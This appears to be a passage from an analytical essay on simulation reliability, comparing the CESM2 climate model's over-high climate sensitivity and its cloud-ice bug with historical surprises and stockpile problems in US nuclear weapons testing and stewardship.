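Jiang Zhu, then at the University of Michigan, and two colleagues tested CESM2 on a very different climate, that of the Early Eocene, a warm period about 50 million years ago. According to Harvey (2020), in *Climate models got hotter. Why they might be overshooting*, the simulated climate was far too hot.

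They then simulated the coldest part of the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago. Carbon dioxide stood at 190 parts per million, compared with about 280 before the Industrial Revolution, and huge ice sheets covered much of the northern continents. Chemical traces in ocean sediments and other indirect evidence suggest that the world was 4.4 to 6.8°C colder than in pre-industrial times. Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues (2021) reported in *Assessment of Equilibrium Climate Sensitivity of the Community Earth System Model* that CESM2 cooled by more than 11°C under these conditions, and concluded that its sensitivity was incompatible with the ice-age evidence. NCAR's project page for the experiment, *CESM2 Last Glacial Maximum Simulation*, calls the high sensitivity "unrealistic".

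To find the cause, Zhu's group replaced parts of the cloud code one at a time with the versions from the previous model. They used a coarser grid and ran each variant for 100 simulated years. The unmodified model cooled by 9.0°C and was still cooling. With the older treatment of turbulence it cooled by 8.9°C, so the change in that treatment was not the cause. With the older method of forming ice crystals it cooled by only 5.9°C, and with the older treatment of how droplets and crystals grow, by 6.3°C. Both results were within the range of the evidence.

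The group did not want to go back to the old code, because the new methods had a better basis in physics. They examined the new code and found a cap on the number of ice crystals in a cloud. Programmers had added the cap to an earlier version to stop crystals forming too freely. Later developers introduced a new way of forming ice but did not update the cap. The new process could add to the mass of ice but not to the number of crystals, so the crystals grew too large and fell out of the clouds too quickly. This left the clouds with too little ice, which weakened the damping that Schmidt described.

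Removing the cap produced about ten times too many ice crystals in some parts of the atmosphere. The group reduced the excess by having the model calculate these cloud processes every 75 seconds instead of every 600. The corrected version also includes a few small adjustments.

| | CESM2 as released | CESM2 corrected | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate sensitivity | 5.3°C | 3.9°C | No direct observation |
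| Ice-age cooling | More than 11°C | 6.7°C, heading for about 7.3°C | 4.4 to 6.8°C |
| Warming, 1850 to 2014 | Close to observed | Close to observed | About 1.1°C |
| Aerosol cooling through clouds (watts per square metre) | 1.7 | 1.3 | Poorly known |

The two versions match the observed warming since 1850 about equally well, although their sensitivities differ by 1.4°C. The released version warms more in response to greenhouse gases, but its aerosols also cool the climate more, and the extra warming and extra cooling roughly cancel over the historical period. Even if carbon dioxide suddenly quadruples, most of the difference between the versions appears only after the first 20 years. Fitting the line to those 20 years alone gives estimated sensitivities of 3.4 and 3.2°C.

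The ice age can't serve as an independent test of the corrected model, because the group chose the correction for producing a plausible ice age. The Eocene could, but that work was still under way when the group published the correction. The corrected model's ice age is also slightly too cold, and while its cloud extent is more realistic, the pattern of sunlight its clouds reflect is slightly less realistic.

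There is also evidence that the fault in the ice code doesn't explain all of the high sensitivity. *On the links between ice nucleation, cloud phase, and climate sensitivity* describes experiments with several very different methods of forming ice in CESM2, using satellite observations to constrain the balance of liquid and ice in the clouds. Every method still gave a strong amplifying cloud feedback, much like that of the released model. The researchers agreed that the update had weakened ice formation too much, partly because of a fault in the model. But if their result is right, repairing the ice formation while keeping the clouds realistic does not by itself lower the sensitivity. The ice age remains good evidence that CESM2 responded too strongly to large changes, but why it did so is less certain.

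### How climate scientists used the "hot" models

The high sensitivities surprised modellers. By May 2020, Harvey reported, at least 14 of about 40 new models had sensitivities above 4.5°C. Zeke Hausfather, then at the Breakthrough Institute, a California research organisation, told her that the values conflicted with much of the other evidence but that nobody could rule them out. Reto Knutti of the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology saw a chance to find out whether such sensitivities were plausible. He expected a comparison of all the models to take a year or two, which was too long for the next IPCC report.

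By then, other researchers were estimating climate sensitivity without averaging the models' own values. A large assessment led by Steven Sherwood, published in 2020, combined evidence about individual feedbacks, warming since the nineteenth century, and past climates. It used models to help interpret this evidence but did not count a model's own sensitivity as evidence. Curtis and colleagues give the resulting 66 percent range as 2.6 to 3.9°C.

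The IPCC took a similar approach in 2021. Its best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and a very likely range of 2 to 5°C. The likely range was half as wide as before, although the models' range had grown. The IPCC also based its projections of global temperature on several lines of evidence, including the warming already observed, instead of simply averaging the CMIP6 models.

Many other researchers went on using the simple average. In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, Hausfather and four colleagues, including Schmidt and Zelinka, warned them about the "hot model" problem. They advised researchers who needed to know how warm a particular decade would be to use the IPCC's assessed warming, or to leave out models whose response to carbon dioxide fell outside the IPCC's likely range. Researchers studying the effects of warming could often avoid the problem by looking at a given level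 of warming, such as 2°C, regardless of when the world reaches it, because a model that reaches 2°C too early may still describe a world at 2°C quite well.

This advice depends on the assessed range being right. Much of the evidence against the hot models was that they had warmed faster than the Earth in recent decades. But the eastern tropical Pacific had warmed less than most models simulated, and cool water there encourages low clouds that reflect sunlight. If the weaker warming there was a temporary natural swing, it slowed the observed global warming and made the hot models look less accurate than they were.

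### Satellite evidence against the low end

Newer evidence comes from the Earth's energy imbalance, the R in the first formula. CERES, a set of American satellite instruments, has tracked it since 2001 by comparing the sunlight that reaches the Earth with the sunlight and heat that leave it. The imbalance has grown faster than in most models.

In *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025) found that the trend in the total imbalance was of little use for estimating climate sensitivity. The separate trends in absorbed sunlight and emitted heat were more useful. In high-sensitivity models, the planet absorbs much more sunlight as it loses reflective ice and cloud, and its warmer surface radiates much more heat. Both changes are small in low-sensitivity models. Because the two changes partly cancel, models with very different sensitivities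 can have similar trends in the total.

When Myhre and colleagues compared the two parts separately with the satellite data for 2001 to 2023, every model with a sensitivity of 2.93°C or below fell outside the observed range. To check whether the unusual pattern of ocean temperatures could be responsible, they gave some models the observed temperatures, but the changes in the low-sensitivity models were still too small. Aerosols could reconcile a sensitivity of 2.5°C with the data only if the warming effect of falling pollution had been at least 50 percent larger than estimated.

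This is strong evidence against the lowest sensitivity values but weaker evidence for any particular higher value. For each degree of warming, the observed increase in absorbed sunlight was larger than in any CMIP6 model. The high-sensitivity models came closest, but they are also missing something, which may be unrelated to sensitivity.

*Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (Bimpiri, Hocking and Mauritsen, 2026) compared the size of the imbalance, as well as its trend, in 239 runs of 30 models with satellite data. For 2001 to 2025, 13 of the 30 models had an average imbalance consistent with the data, and the best matches had sensitivities between 3 and 5°C. Only 10 models had a consistent trend, and in most of the others the imbalance rose too little.

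They thought the mismatch pointed to natural swings or to errors in the outside influences, such as aerosols, because the simulated imbalance was larger than observed at the start of the period and smaller at the end. They did not conclude that the models' sensitivities were too low. As with sea ice, the result depended on the number of runs. Myhre and colleagues used one run per model for their overall comparison and found that the imbalance in 2023 was higher than in any of those runs. Bimpiri and colleagues used all 239 runs and found it within the models' range.

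Gyuleva, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*, tried to reconcile the satellite data with the temperature record, but found no model that matched the trends in both. They also estimated the transient climate response, which is the warming reached by the time carbon dioxide has doubled, if it rises by 1 percent a year. This is lower than the climate sensitivity because the oceans have not finished warming by then. Their estimate was 1.2 to 2.2°C based on surface temperatures from 1981 to 2024, and 1.8 to 3.0°C based on the energy imbalance from 2001 to 2024.

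Removing an estimate of natural variability did not close the gap. Using 2001 to 2024 for both measurements closed part of it and gave a revised range of 1.9 to 2.6°C, compared with the IPCC's very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4°C. Gyuleva and colleagues concluded that it was "increasingly difficult to exclude high sensitivity models entirely". But only one family of models then matched both trends, so the method relies on a relationship between models, most of which fail to reproduce both observed trends at once.

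Research on past climates has moved toward lower estimates. Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Paleoclimate pattern effects help constrain climate sensitivity and 21st century warming*, explain that ice sheets and vegetation affected where past warming and cooling occurred, and that feedbacks vary by location. A reanalysis of the last ice age that accounted for this found that ice sheets concentrated the cooling outside the tropics, where feedbacks amplify it. The climate was therefore more sensitive to ice-age conditions than it is to carbon dioxide today. Combined with other evidence, this gave a best estimate of 2.9°C, with a 66 percent range of 2.4 to 3.5°C. That range overlaps with the 3 to 5°C of Bimpiri and colleagues only between 3 and 3.5°C. Neither range is a hard limit, but together they fit the IPCC's best estimate better than a sensitivity of 2 or 5°C.

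The next generation of models, CMIP7, has not yet changed these findings. *CMIP7 Updates for modelling groups* (2026), from CMIP IPO, the office that coordinates the project, announced on June 4 that the project's archive was ready to receive data. In September, Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) reported that the first runs had taken place in the spring and that initial results were due later in the year.

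### A failed check without a failed forecast

The high sensitivities do not count as a surprise, because the models disagree with each other and there is no outcome yet to check them against. Carbon dioxide has not doubled since pre-industrial times, and even if it had, the full warming would take centuries to arrive. Researchers were startled in 2019 and 2020, but by the output of their own models. A sensitivity near 3°C would fall within the IPCC's range, while one above 5°C would surprise people who relied on the IPCC and show that the hot models were right.

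CESM2 failed a hindcast of a climate far outside the conditions its developers had used to adjust it. The failure exposed an error before anybody could observe the warming the model predicted. The sensitivity forecasts are therefore still unresolved. Counting each hot model as a miss would inflate the surprise rate, and it is too early to count the IPCC's range as a success.

The evidence that CESM2's sensitivity might be too high came from outside the model's usual checks. Other models gave lower sensitivities, and scientists could test CESM2 against the ice age, a large change in climate whose approximate size they already knew. A version of CESM2 with a sensitivity of 5.3°C fits the temperature record since 1850 about as well as one with 3.9°C, so researchers with only that model and that record would have had little reason to doubt the higher figure.

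## Nuclear weapon surprises while full tests were still possible

Until 1992, American weapons designers could predict the yield of a new device (the energy it would release), then explode it and compare the prediction with the measured yield. They usually got an answer much sooner than climate scientists, who will not know for a long time which models had the right sensitivity.

Weapon designers made their predictions with simulations that they had adjusted to match earlier tests, supplemented by experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Miller, Brown and Alonso (1987) described the weaknesses of this method in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability*. They were managers at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The simulations approximated the physics and left out fine detail, and an error in an early stage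 of the explosion carried over into every later stage. The simulations usually got the general trends right, but were sometimes badly wrong. Designers also worked around known mismatches, such as the long-standing "energy balance" anomaly, for which they had no accepted explanation.

*Tickling the Sleeping Dragon's Tail* (Frankel, Scouras and Ullrich, 2021), a Johns Hopkins study of whether to resume testing, divides the surprises from the 1,054 US tests into three groups: the performance and safety of the weapons, the physical effects of an explosion on its surroundings, and the damage to military equipment. Some of these cases are not surprises in the sense defined earlier. In 1962, for example, a 1.4-megaton explosion 400 kilometres above the Pacific produced an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that disrupts electrical equipment, which put out streetlights in Honolulu. If nobody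 had anticipated the pulse, as the study reports, it did not contradict any prediction.

Their grouping describes what went wrong but not why. Sorting the cases by cause is more useful for judging whether similar failures could happen in another field.

### Castle Bravo and a missing source of energy

On March 1, 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test called Castle Bravo. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, the bomb's designers had predicted a yield of roughly five to six megatons (million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014) describes Castle Bravo as the largest nuclear test in American history.

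The designers had underestimated how much energy the solid fusion fuel would release. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had treated the contribution of one as negligible. The missing energy came from a process they had left out, so calculating the other reactions more precisely would not have helped. In the falling-ball example, the omitted process is air resistance.

Bravo was a surprise because its yield was at least two and a half times the prediction. But the prediction had little validation, because Bravo was the first American test of a hydrogen bomb with solid fuel and designers had no earlier result that could have revealed the mistake.

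The error in the predicted yield also undermined the safety precautions. Radioactive debris fell across 7,000 square miles, according to the Nuclear Museum, and contaminated people on nearby atolls, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. It was the worst radiological disaster in US history.

### Conditions that no full test had covered

The W80, a warhead for air-launched cruise missiles, was about to enter service when Los Alamos, the other design laboratory, tested one at the lowest temperature the military required. Earlier nuclear tests had succeeded, and non-nuclear experiments at the same low temperature had revealed no problems. But the first stage of the explosion released only a small fraction of the expected energy, too little to set off the second stage.

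Los Alamos changed the design, and another cold test succeeded. The simulation had not predicted the earlier failure, and Miller and colleagues wrote in 1987 that designers still could not reproduce it from basic physics.

The W80's designers put too much confidence in partial experiments. They had tested the effects of cold only in experiments without a nuclear explosion, and the fault appeared only in a nuclear test at low temperature. After the failure, they began testing other weapons at low temperatures, and in the early 1980s they found a similar but milder weakness in the B61 bomb.

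Engineers had the same difficulty with missile equipment. A re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere, and it might have to survive X-rays from a defender's nuclear explosion. Machines on the ground could reproduce some effects of such an explosion one at a time, but none could reproduce them all together at full strength. When the Defense Department exposed the Mk 12 re-entry vehicle to an underground nuclear explosion, its heat shield failed. Frankel and colleagues write that the analysis before the test had overlooked the kinds of damage that occurred.

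The damaged vehicle is labeled a Mk 21A in the credit for their photograph, so one of the labels must be wrong. The broader finding doesn't depend on the photograph, because Miller and colleagues reported unexpected results in underground tests of every American strategic missile system except the Minuteman II. Frankel and colleagues also recall a senior official saying in the 1980s that every major military system had produced surprises the first time it went through such a test. The official's remark is reported from memory, and public accounts rarely give the size of the surprises, so some may have been minor.

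The underground tests also reproduced the conditions of an attack imperfectly. Their yields were often far below those of the weapons the equipment might face, the X-ray pulses were shorter than engineers wanted, and neutrons arrived too soon after the X-rays. A re-entry vehicle could pass and still have a weakness the test did not reveal.

### Two shortfalls that nobody could explain

Routine inspections of the W68, the warhead for the Poseidon submarine missile, found that its chemical explosive was decomposing and damaging the detonators. Livermore decided to rebuild the warheads with a more stable explosive, which it had already tested in a version of the W68 during the original development. Some other materials had to change because their suppliers had gone out of business, but nobody thought these changes mattered.

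Livermore then tested a rebuilt warhead under simulated extreme conditions, and the yield was lower than the earlier test had led designers to expect. Miller and colleagues could not say whether the new explosive, the other changes or some combination was responsible. They thought even a fresh batch of the old explosive might have given a similar result. The yield was still high enough for the Navy to use the warhead. But when the Navy later asked to relax some demanding maintenance procedures, Livermore advised against it, largely because of the unexplained result.

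The W84, a warhead for ground-launched cruise missiles, had a similar problem even though it had not been rebuilt. Its production version differed in several small ways from the version Livermore had tested during development, and designers had judged each difference harmless. But a unit that had been in service for a year, slightly modified to simulate ageing, gave a lower yield than expected, only three years after the final yield test of the development version. Livermore needed another nuclear test to certify a fix and make sure the warhead was not close to failing.

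The known changes could not account for the lost yield in either case. Miller and colleagues concluded that a production detail nobody had thought to specify must have mattered. Their inference is reasonable but depends on the calculations they used to rule out the known changes. If those calculations underestimated the effect of a documented change, the error could have been in the modeled physics even if the specifications were complete. They could not tell which had happened, and they wrote in 1987 that both shortfalls remained unexplained, although the laboratory had resolved the practical problems.

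### Nearly three years without tests

The United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. *The Containment of Underground Nuclear Explosions* records 13 American tests in the last seven days of October, just before the moratorium began. Seven new American designs entered the stockpile during the moratorium. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and the United States followed.

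The moratorium began with no recognised problems in the stockpile, but concerns about accidents soon arose. A weapon is one-point safe if an accidental explosion starting at a single point in its chemical explosive produces no significant nuclear yield. When scientists analysed the latest data on the B28 bomb, they realised their earlier safety tests had not covered the worst case. Production slowed drastically, and the Air Force put bomber missions in Europe on hold at a time of high international tension. Fortunately, an earlier nuclear test had provided data on a safer design, so the laboratory could switch to it.

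Small experiments that released almost no nuclear energy exposed similar concerns about other weapons, some already in the stockpile. Designers could not confidently refit many of these weapons until testing resumed. In 1961, for example, Los Alamos concluded that the B43 bomb was not one-point safe under all conditions, and needed a long series of tests to develop a version that was.

These safety cases resemble CESM2's failed simulation of the last ice age because scientists lost confidence in a prediction before the event it concerned had happened. No B28 had produced a nuclear explosion in an accident, so the discovery counts more as a failed check than a surprise. It was also a success for the people who reanalysed the data, since they found the gap without a full test.

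Attempts to fix problems during the moratorium led to worse surprises. Testing stopped before Livermore had made the W47, the warhead for the Polaris submarine missile, one-point safe, so the lab added a mechanical safety device, a method that had worked in other weapons. Inspectors later found that corrosion had jammed the device in many of the warheads they sampled. A large and growing fraction of the W47s would have been duds.

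The W52 missile warhead is perhaps the closest historical parallel to maintaining a stockpile by simulation. In 1959 two accidental explosions at Los Alamos killed six people. The W52 used the same type of explosive, so Los Alamos redesigned it with a safer one, relying on computer calculations and non-nuclear experiments. The scientists were so confident in the new design that they did not test it promptly even after the testing moratorium ended. The redesigned warhead entered the stockpile in April 1962. When they tested one, it produced only a fraction of the expected yield, too little to be militarily acceptable. Within three months they had successfully tested another redesign.

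The simulations of 1959 were crude. Miller and colleagues accepted that computer modelling had improved greatly since then, but wrote that an experienced designer in 1987 would still refuse to change a weapon's explosive without a nuclear test. They may have underestimated what later computers could do. But the experts who approved the W52 trusted their calculations despite knowing their limits.

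### The count behind "one-third"

Miller and colleagues also wrote that one-third of all weapon designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of those cases, a nuclear test had revealed the problem.

According to their detailed history, six of Livermore's 16 designs needed such tests, as did nine of the 25 from Los Alamos. Together that is 15 of 41, or 37 percent. Three-quarters of 15 is about 11. By the same account, nuclear tests revealed problems in three of the Livermore weapons, so about eight of the nine Los Alamos cases must also have come to light that way.

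| Problem | Designs |
|---|---|
| Unexpected sensitivity to radioactive ageing | W45, B28/W49, B43, W44, W50, B57, W59 |
| Concern about a nuclear explosion in an accident | W47, B43, W44, W50, B57, W59, one classified Livermore weapon |
| Chemical explosive that deteriorated or needed replacing for safety | W45, W52, W68, B61 |
| Poor performance in the cold | W80, B61 |
| Unexplained low yield in a production or rebuilt weapon | W68, W84 |
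| Corrosion, and vulnerability to missile defences | W47 |
| A part that Livermore could not manufacture as planned | W79 |

Several weapons appear more than once because they had more than one problem. The first row shows that the 15 cases were far from independent. Radioactive materials decay at a known rate, but designers had misjudged how the decay would affect the explosion. An aged W45 and an aged B43 each gave half the expected yield. The same misunderstanding affected seven designs, nearly half of the list, and is the kind of shared cause that the National Research Council warned about.

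A few of the 15 were not surprises. Livermore knew that the W79 artillery shell fell short of its original requirements when it entered service, and a later test certified an improvement. For the classified weapon, a nuclear test removed a safety concern. The W80 failed before it entered the stockpile, so its further tests were only loosely "post-deployment." But the list also leaves out stockpile problems that scientists corrected without a nuclear test, which Miller and colleagues say were the majority. The one-third figure therefore measures how often weapons needed more tests, not how often predictions failed.

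Miller and colleagues were arguing to keep testing. *U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Owens, 1987), a Heritage Foundation paper from April of that year, described a pending bill to cut off funds for tests above one kiloton, far below the existing limit of 150. Six members of Congress had also asked Livermore whether past problems justified continued testing. Miller and colleagues answered that they did, and that it would be "imprudent" to accept further limits. Their interest in the outcome is a reason to examine which problems they chose to count, though it doesn't make the cases they listed, weapon by weapon, false.

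### Why first tests usually went well

The designers had a much better record with new devices. Miller and colleagues agreed that the first test of a new design usually matched the prediction, but warned that this was weak evidence about the stockpile's reliability.

They gave two reasons for the success. First, the people making the predictions either had long experience of nuclear tests or had their work reviewed by colleagues who did. Second, most new designs were cautious variations on established ones, with margins generous enough that a moderate error in the calculation would not cause a failure. Turning a device into a weapon used up those margins, because engineers reduced its size or weight, added safety and security features, and had to make it work in extreme heat and cold. Surprises such as the W80's came at this later stage.

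Suppose, for example, that a device needs 100 units of some input to work, and the simulation can be wrong by 15 units either way. If designers aim for 130, the device will still get at least 115 and work. If engineers later trim the design to 110, the same error can leave it with only 95, and it will fail even though the simulation is as accurate as before.

Ray Kidder, a senior weapons physicist at Livermore, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same record. *No Serious Problems* (Mello, 1995), written for a group opposed to expensive new weapons facilities, quotes his findings at length. Over the previous decade, all but one of the new designs for the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon had performed satisfactorily the first time. The exception was a more complex design that failed again after a redesign, and no weapon in the stockpile used it. Kidder reasoned that because every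 device differs slightly from its simulated version, designs that were sensitive to small differences would have failed more often.

Kidder's argument works well for the small variations of ordinary manufacturing. It applies less well to weapons that engineers have trimmed, or to temperatures that the first tests did not cover. Kidder also examined more direct evidence, tests of production weapons, and found that their yields were close to the predictions as well. But censors removed the number of those tests from the public version of his report, so outsiders can't tell whether the W68 and W84 were two failures among a handful of tests or among many.

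### Ray Kidder's reply

Kidder wrote his report because the members of Congress had asked for him by name. According to Marsh (1993), in *Nuclear Testing and the 1992 Moratorium*, a study for the Navy, Livermore agreed to release him only if it could submit a second report. Miller and colleagues wrote that one, so Congress received two reports from the same laboratory, dated the same month, with opposite conclusions.

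In *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, Kidder reviewed 14 designs that advocates of testing had often cited. He concluded that they had "little if any relevance" to the reliability of the 1987 stockpile, mainly because most of those 14 weapons had gone into service without adequate testing.

Nine of the 14 dated from the 1960s, and Kidder called them the "Sixties Nine". The laboratories had hurried to finish tests before the moratorium, with 30 American tests in the month before it began, according to a count by Kidder that Frankel and colleagues cite. They then hurried to build weapons while it lasted. Kidder wrote that the resulting stockpile was "very poorly tested by today's standards". Designers at the time also had less experience, weaker computers and a poorer understanding of how the weapons worked. By 1987 they had had another 25 years of tests, and nobody had rushed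 the newer weapons into service.

The other five problems arose in the 1980s, after most of those excuses had gone. Mello summarises Kidder's explanation of each:

- In two cases, the production weapon differed from the tested prototype, and nobody had tested the production version. One worked and the other did not.
- In two more, nobody had tested the weapon after exposing it to the harsh conditions it might meet between storage and its target. Again, one worked and one did not.
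- In the last, Livermore had changed an explosive that it had never tested adequately in the first place. This appears to be the W68.

Kidder considered a weapon adequately tested if the laboratory had exploded a production unit, preferably one withdrawn from the stockpile, after first simulating, as far as possible, the most severe conditions it would face. Such tests had become routine by the 1980s. He concluded that designers could be highly confident in the existing weapons and could rebuild them without further nuclear tests, provided they used the original materials. He also asked for a programme to secure those materials in preparation for a test ban.

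In response to the charge of inadequate testing, Miller and colleagues wrote that no weapon was ever "thoroughly tested", because a design usually went through fewer than ten nuclear tests in its lifetime, too few to cover every combination of age, temperature and handling. In each case on their list, experts had considered the testing adequate when the weapon entered service. Miller and colleagues suspected that critics were applying a standard that was obvious only afterwards.

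This objection is somewhat persuasive for the 1980s cases, in which experienced designers had judged the small changes to the W84 harmless, but less so for the W52, which went into the stockpile without a nuclear test of its new explosive. Kidder's standard also doesn't depend on hindsight, since anyone can check in advance whether the laboratory has exploded a production unit.

The two sides were partly answering different questions. When a trusted weapon fell far short of experts' predictions, that was a surprise, even if they should have tested it more. Kidder was asking whether those surprises gave reason to doubt other weapons, which had passed the tests that the earlier ones had not been given. The amount of testing matters a great deal for that question. By his own explanation, when designers relied on calculations to cover an untested change or condition, the calculations sometimes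 failed, even in the 1980s.

Miller and colleagues' own report partly supports Kidder. Half of the ten new designs deployed by 1964 developed problems that needed further nuclear tests. Of the 11 designs in the 1987 stockpile introduced since 1970, three had such problems, and a fourth needed a substantial redesign to meet newer standards. That is an improvement, but the numbers are small and the newer weapons had had less time to show faults. Most faults were also not serious. Mello reports a Sandia National Laboratories study of some 300 stockpile problems over 30 years, which found that fewer than a tenth would have reduced a weapon's chance of reaching its certified yield by 10 percent or more.

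Later reviews mostly supported Kidder's view. The National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002) found that almost all the cited problems either had not required nuclear tests to correct or resulted from inadequate testing during development. The finding was not fully independent, because the report cited Kidder's earlier analyses. The Academy added that all the failures had occurred within three years of the weapon entering the stockpile. Kidder had counted the W68 as the one weapon with reliability problems after more than four years, so the Academy may have treated the rebuilt W68 as a new weapon.

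The Academy accepted that without nuclear tests the laboratories could not certify a new design as confidently as the weapons already in the stockpile, and it advised against introducing one.

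## Weapon-physics problems explained or found after testing ended

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, so scientists can no longer check predictions about its warheads against newly measured yields. Supporters of stockpile stewardship judge the programme by what scientists have learned without nuclear tests. They tend to group together an old anomaly that Livermore explained, a fault that scientists found by simulation, and a feared form of ageing that has not appeared. These are different kinds of evidence about how far to trust the simulations.

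### Energy that seemed to go missing

In the 1960s, Livermore developed its first simulations that followed the flow of matter and radiation in two dimensions. When designers applied them to past nuclear tests, the energy did not add up, and the tests seemed to break the law of conservation of energy. George Miller, who co-wrote the 1987 report to Congress and later directed Livermore, recounts this in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025).

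The law was not in doubt, so something had to be wrong with the simulations or with the interpretation of the measurements. Both were hard to check because instruments could not probe far into an exploding weapon, and scientists inferred even the yield indirectly. Designers called the mismatch the "energy balance" problem and calibrated their codes to get around it. Zimmerman and Dorn (2002), in *Computer Simulation and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty*, note that the models behind every weapon in the stockpile contained poorly understood inputs, which often needed adjusting before calculations matched test results. According to Miller, designers often needed different adjustments for different tests within the same family of designs.

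Suppose a code predicts 100 units of energy for a test that produced 90. The designer lowers an uncertain input until the code gives 90. For a similar device, the code with the original input again predicts 100, but the test produced 80, so the designer needs a different setting. Each setting matches its own test, but neither is an obvious choice for a third device. While testing continued, the designer could pick one, explode the device and correct the setting afterwards. After 1992 designers could no longer do this, and every warhead with new parts or decades of ageing posed the same problem as the third device.

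Livermore took about a decade to explain an old anomaly. Physics Today's *LLNL Physicist Omar Hurricane wins prestigious E.O. Lawrence Award* (2009) describes how Hurricane, a physicist who had joined the laboratory 11 years earlier, led a team that identified the underlying processes, built computational tools to make predictions about them, and then ran experiments to check the theory. Miller, who nominated Hurricane for the award, had worked on the problem nearly 30 years before. He said that the search for a physics-based model had failed for years because the physics was so complex.

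Very little of this is public. The announcement says only that the anomaly involved "two vastly different areas of physics". The official citation, in the DOE Office of Science's *Omar Hurricane, 2009*, calls it a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly". The anomaly almost certainly concerned energy balance. A fact sheet from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory credits its scientists with the first three-dimensional quantitative model of energy balance in an exploding weapon, and Miller lists the solution among the programme's most notable achievements. But outsiders do not know how large the discrepancy was, what caused it, or how closely the new model fits the old tests. The citation also makes a weaker claim than the laboratory does, honouring Hurricane for helping to "advance understanding" of the anomaly rather than for solving it.

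Designers knew about the energy-balance mismatch and allowed for it, at least after the 1960s, so it was not a surprise in the sense used here. Explaining it was still useful, because a model that represents the missing physics should work better for an altered warhead than one that relies on an adjusted input. But such a model could be tested only by hindcasting the old explosive tests and by running new experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion.

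### What the codes still could not predict

According to a 2013 National Academies review of the weapons laboratories, the people who wrote the codes acknowledged that they could not yet robustly predict several key processes without calibrating to experiments for each problem. The review's examples were energy flows and boost, in which a small amount of fusion increases the yield of a weapon's first stage.

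This is hard to reconcile with the award four years earlier. "Energy flows" may cover more than the energy balance problem, or the new model may not yet have replaced the old adjustments in every code. *Science, Technology, and Engineering for Stockpile Stewardship*, an undated leaflet from NNSA, the agency that runs the laboratories, also lists energy balance and boost among the programme's challenges. The public documents do not resolve the conflict, but they make it unwise to treat the 2009 award as proof that the codes no longer needed calibration.

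The reviewers also heard about an experiment in which laboratory staff used one of the codes to simulate an implosion, varying the input values, the physical model, and the numerical method, such as the fineness of the grid. All three affected the result, but the input values mattered least. Yet the laboratories estimated uncertainty mainly by varying the inputs. An analyst who varied only those would have understated the uncertainty, much as O'Hagan's calibrations did for the warming object.

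Staff had also replaced an older equation of state, which relates a material's pressure, density and temperature, with a more modern one, and the simulation became less accurate. The old equation may have been cancelling an error elsewhere, as the excess ice may have done in older climate models, or the modern one may have been wrong. Staff re-examined the modern equation in light of very recent results. The reviewers praised this as science working properly and thought it very likely that the code would improve. The episode also shows that experts could not assume that updating one part of a code would improve its predictions.

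The reviewers also worried about the upkeep of the codes. A typical Livermore weapons code had up to a million lines, plus about three million more in shared libraries. The programme's founders had feared losing the experts who remembered nuclear tests. By 2013 both Livermore and Los Alamos also depended on the memories of their code developers, because neither had systematically documented the physics in its codes. At Livermore, the team for each code had shrunk from about 25 people to 17 since the mid-2000s.

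Miller's 2025 paper describes considerable progress since then. The laboratories are moving from codes that match the tests of a single warhead design to codes that match whole categories of designs, often without significant changes in calibration. Matching a whole category this way is better evidence than fitting each test separately. In the earlier example, a designer with two settings can match any two tests, but if a single setting correctly gives 90 for one device and 80 for the other, the code must be capturing some real difference between them. Miller accepts that no single approach can yet reproduce the whole record of American tests.

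### A fault between storage and target

Popular Science's *Advanced Supercomputer Models Supplant Real-World Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that scientists at Livermore found a new problem by simulating a warhead's whole journey, from leaving storage to hitting its target. The simulation revealed flaws that would make the warhead "fail catastrophically", according to Bruce Goodwin, who was in charge of weapons at the laboratory. The flaws were in the weapon's ballistics, not its explosion, and the military fixed them.

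The *Popular Science* article summarizes a *Washington Post* report. The Arms Control Association's *Science Replaces Nuclear Tests* (2011) identifies that report as a front-page story of November 2, 2011. The public evidence for the flaw therefore seems to consist of one newspaper report and a quotation from the official responsible for the work. *Popular Science* does not name the warhead or say how often it would have failed, and dates the discovery only to "several years ago".

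*Popular Science* adds that a physical test could never have revealed the flaw. That is true of an underground nuclear test, because the device does not fly. But engineers also test weapons in flight. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) describes how aircraft drop mock B61 and B83 bombs, without nuclear material, over a range in Nevada to check their flight path and whether their parts survive. Such a test might have exposed a ballistic fault if it had reproduced the right conditions. The simulation could probably cover many more conditions than engineers could afford to test in flight.

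Outsiders also cannot tell whether the prediction was correct, because the military sensibly repaired the weapon instead of waiting to see whether it would fail. Like the discovery that the B28 might not be one-point safe, this was a failed check rather than a surprise. It is a success for simulation, but it also means that a warhead had been in service with a serious flaw that earlier checks had missed. Senator Jon Kyl, who opposed giving up the right to test, drew that lesson, telling the *Post* that the simulations had taught scientists a lot about the weapons, including that their problems were bigger than anyone had realised.

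Simulations can also lead officials to leave a weapon unmodified. In Physics Today's *NNSA touts savings from supercomputing*, Donald Cook, then in charge of the agency's weapons programmes, said that simulations had helped to show that a "very expensive" modification was not needed to correct a problem in one weapon. That conclusion may well have been right, but a mistake of this kind is harder to discover than a false alarm. Engineers can check a predicted fault by inspecting the part, but they have less reason to look further when a simulation predicts that a known problem is harmless, and without a nuclear test they may never find out that the prediction was wrong.

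### Plutonium that aged better than expected

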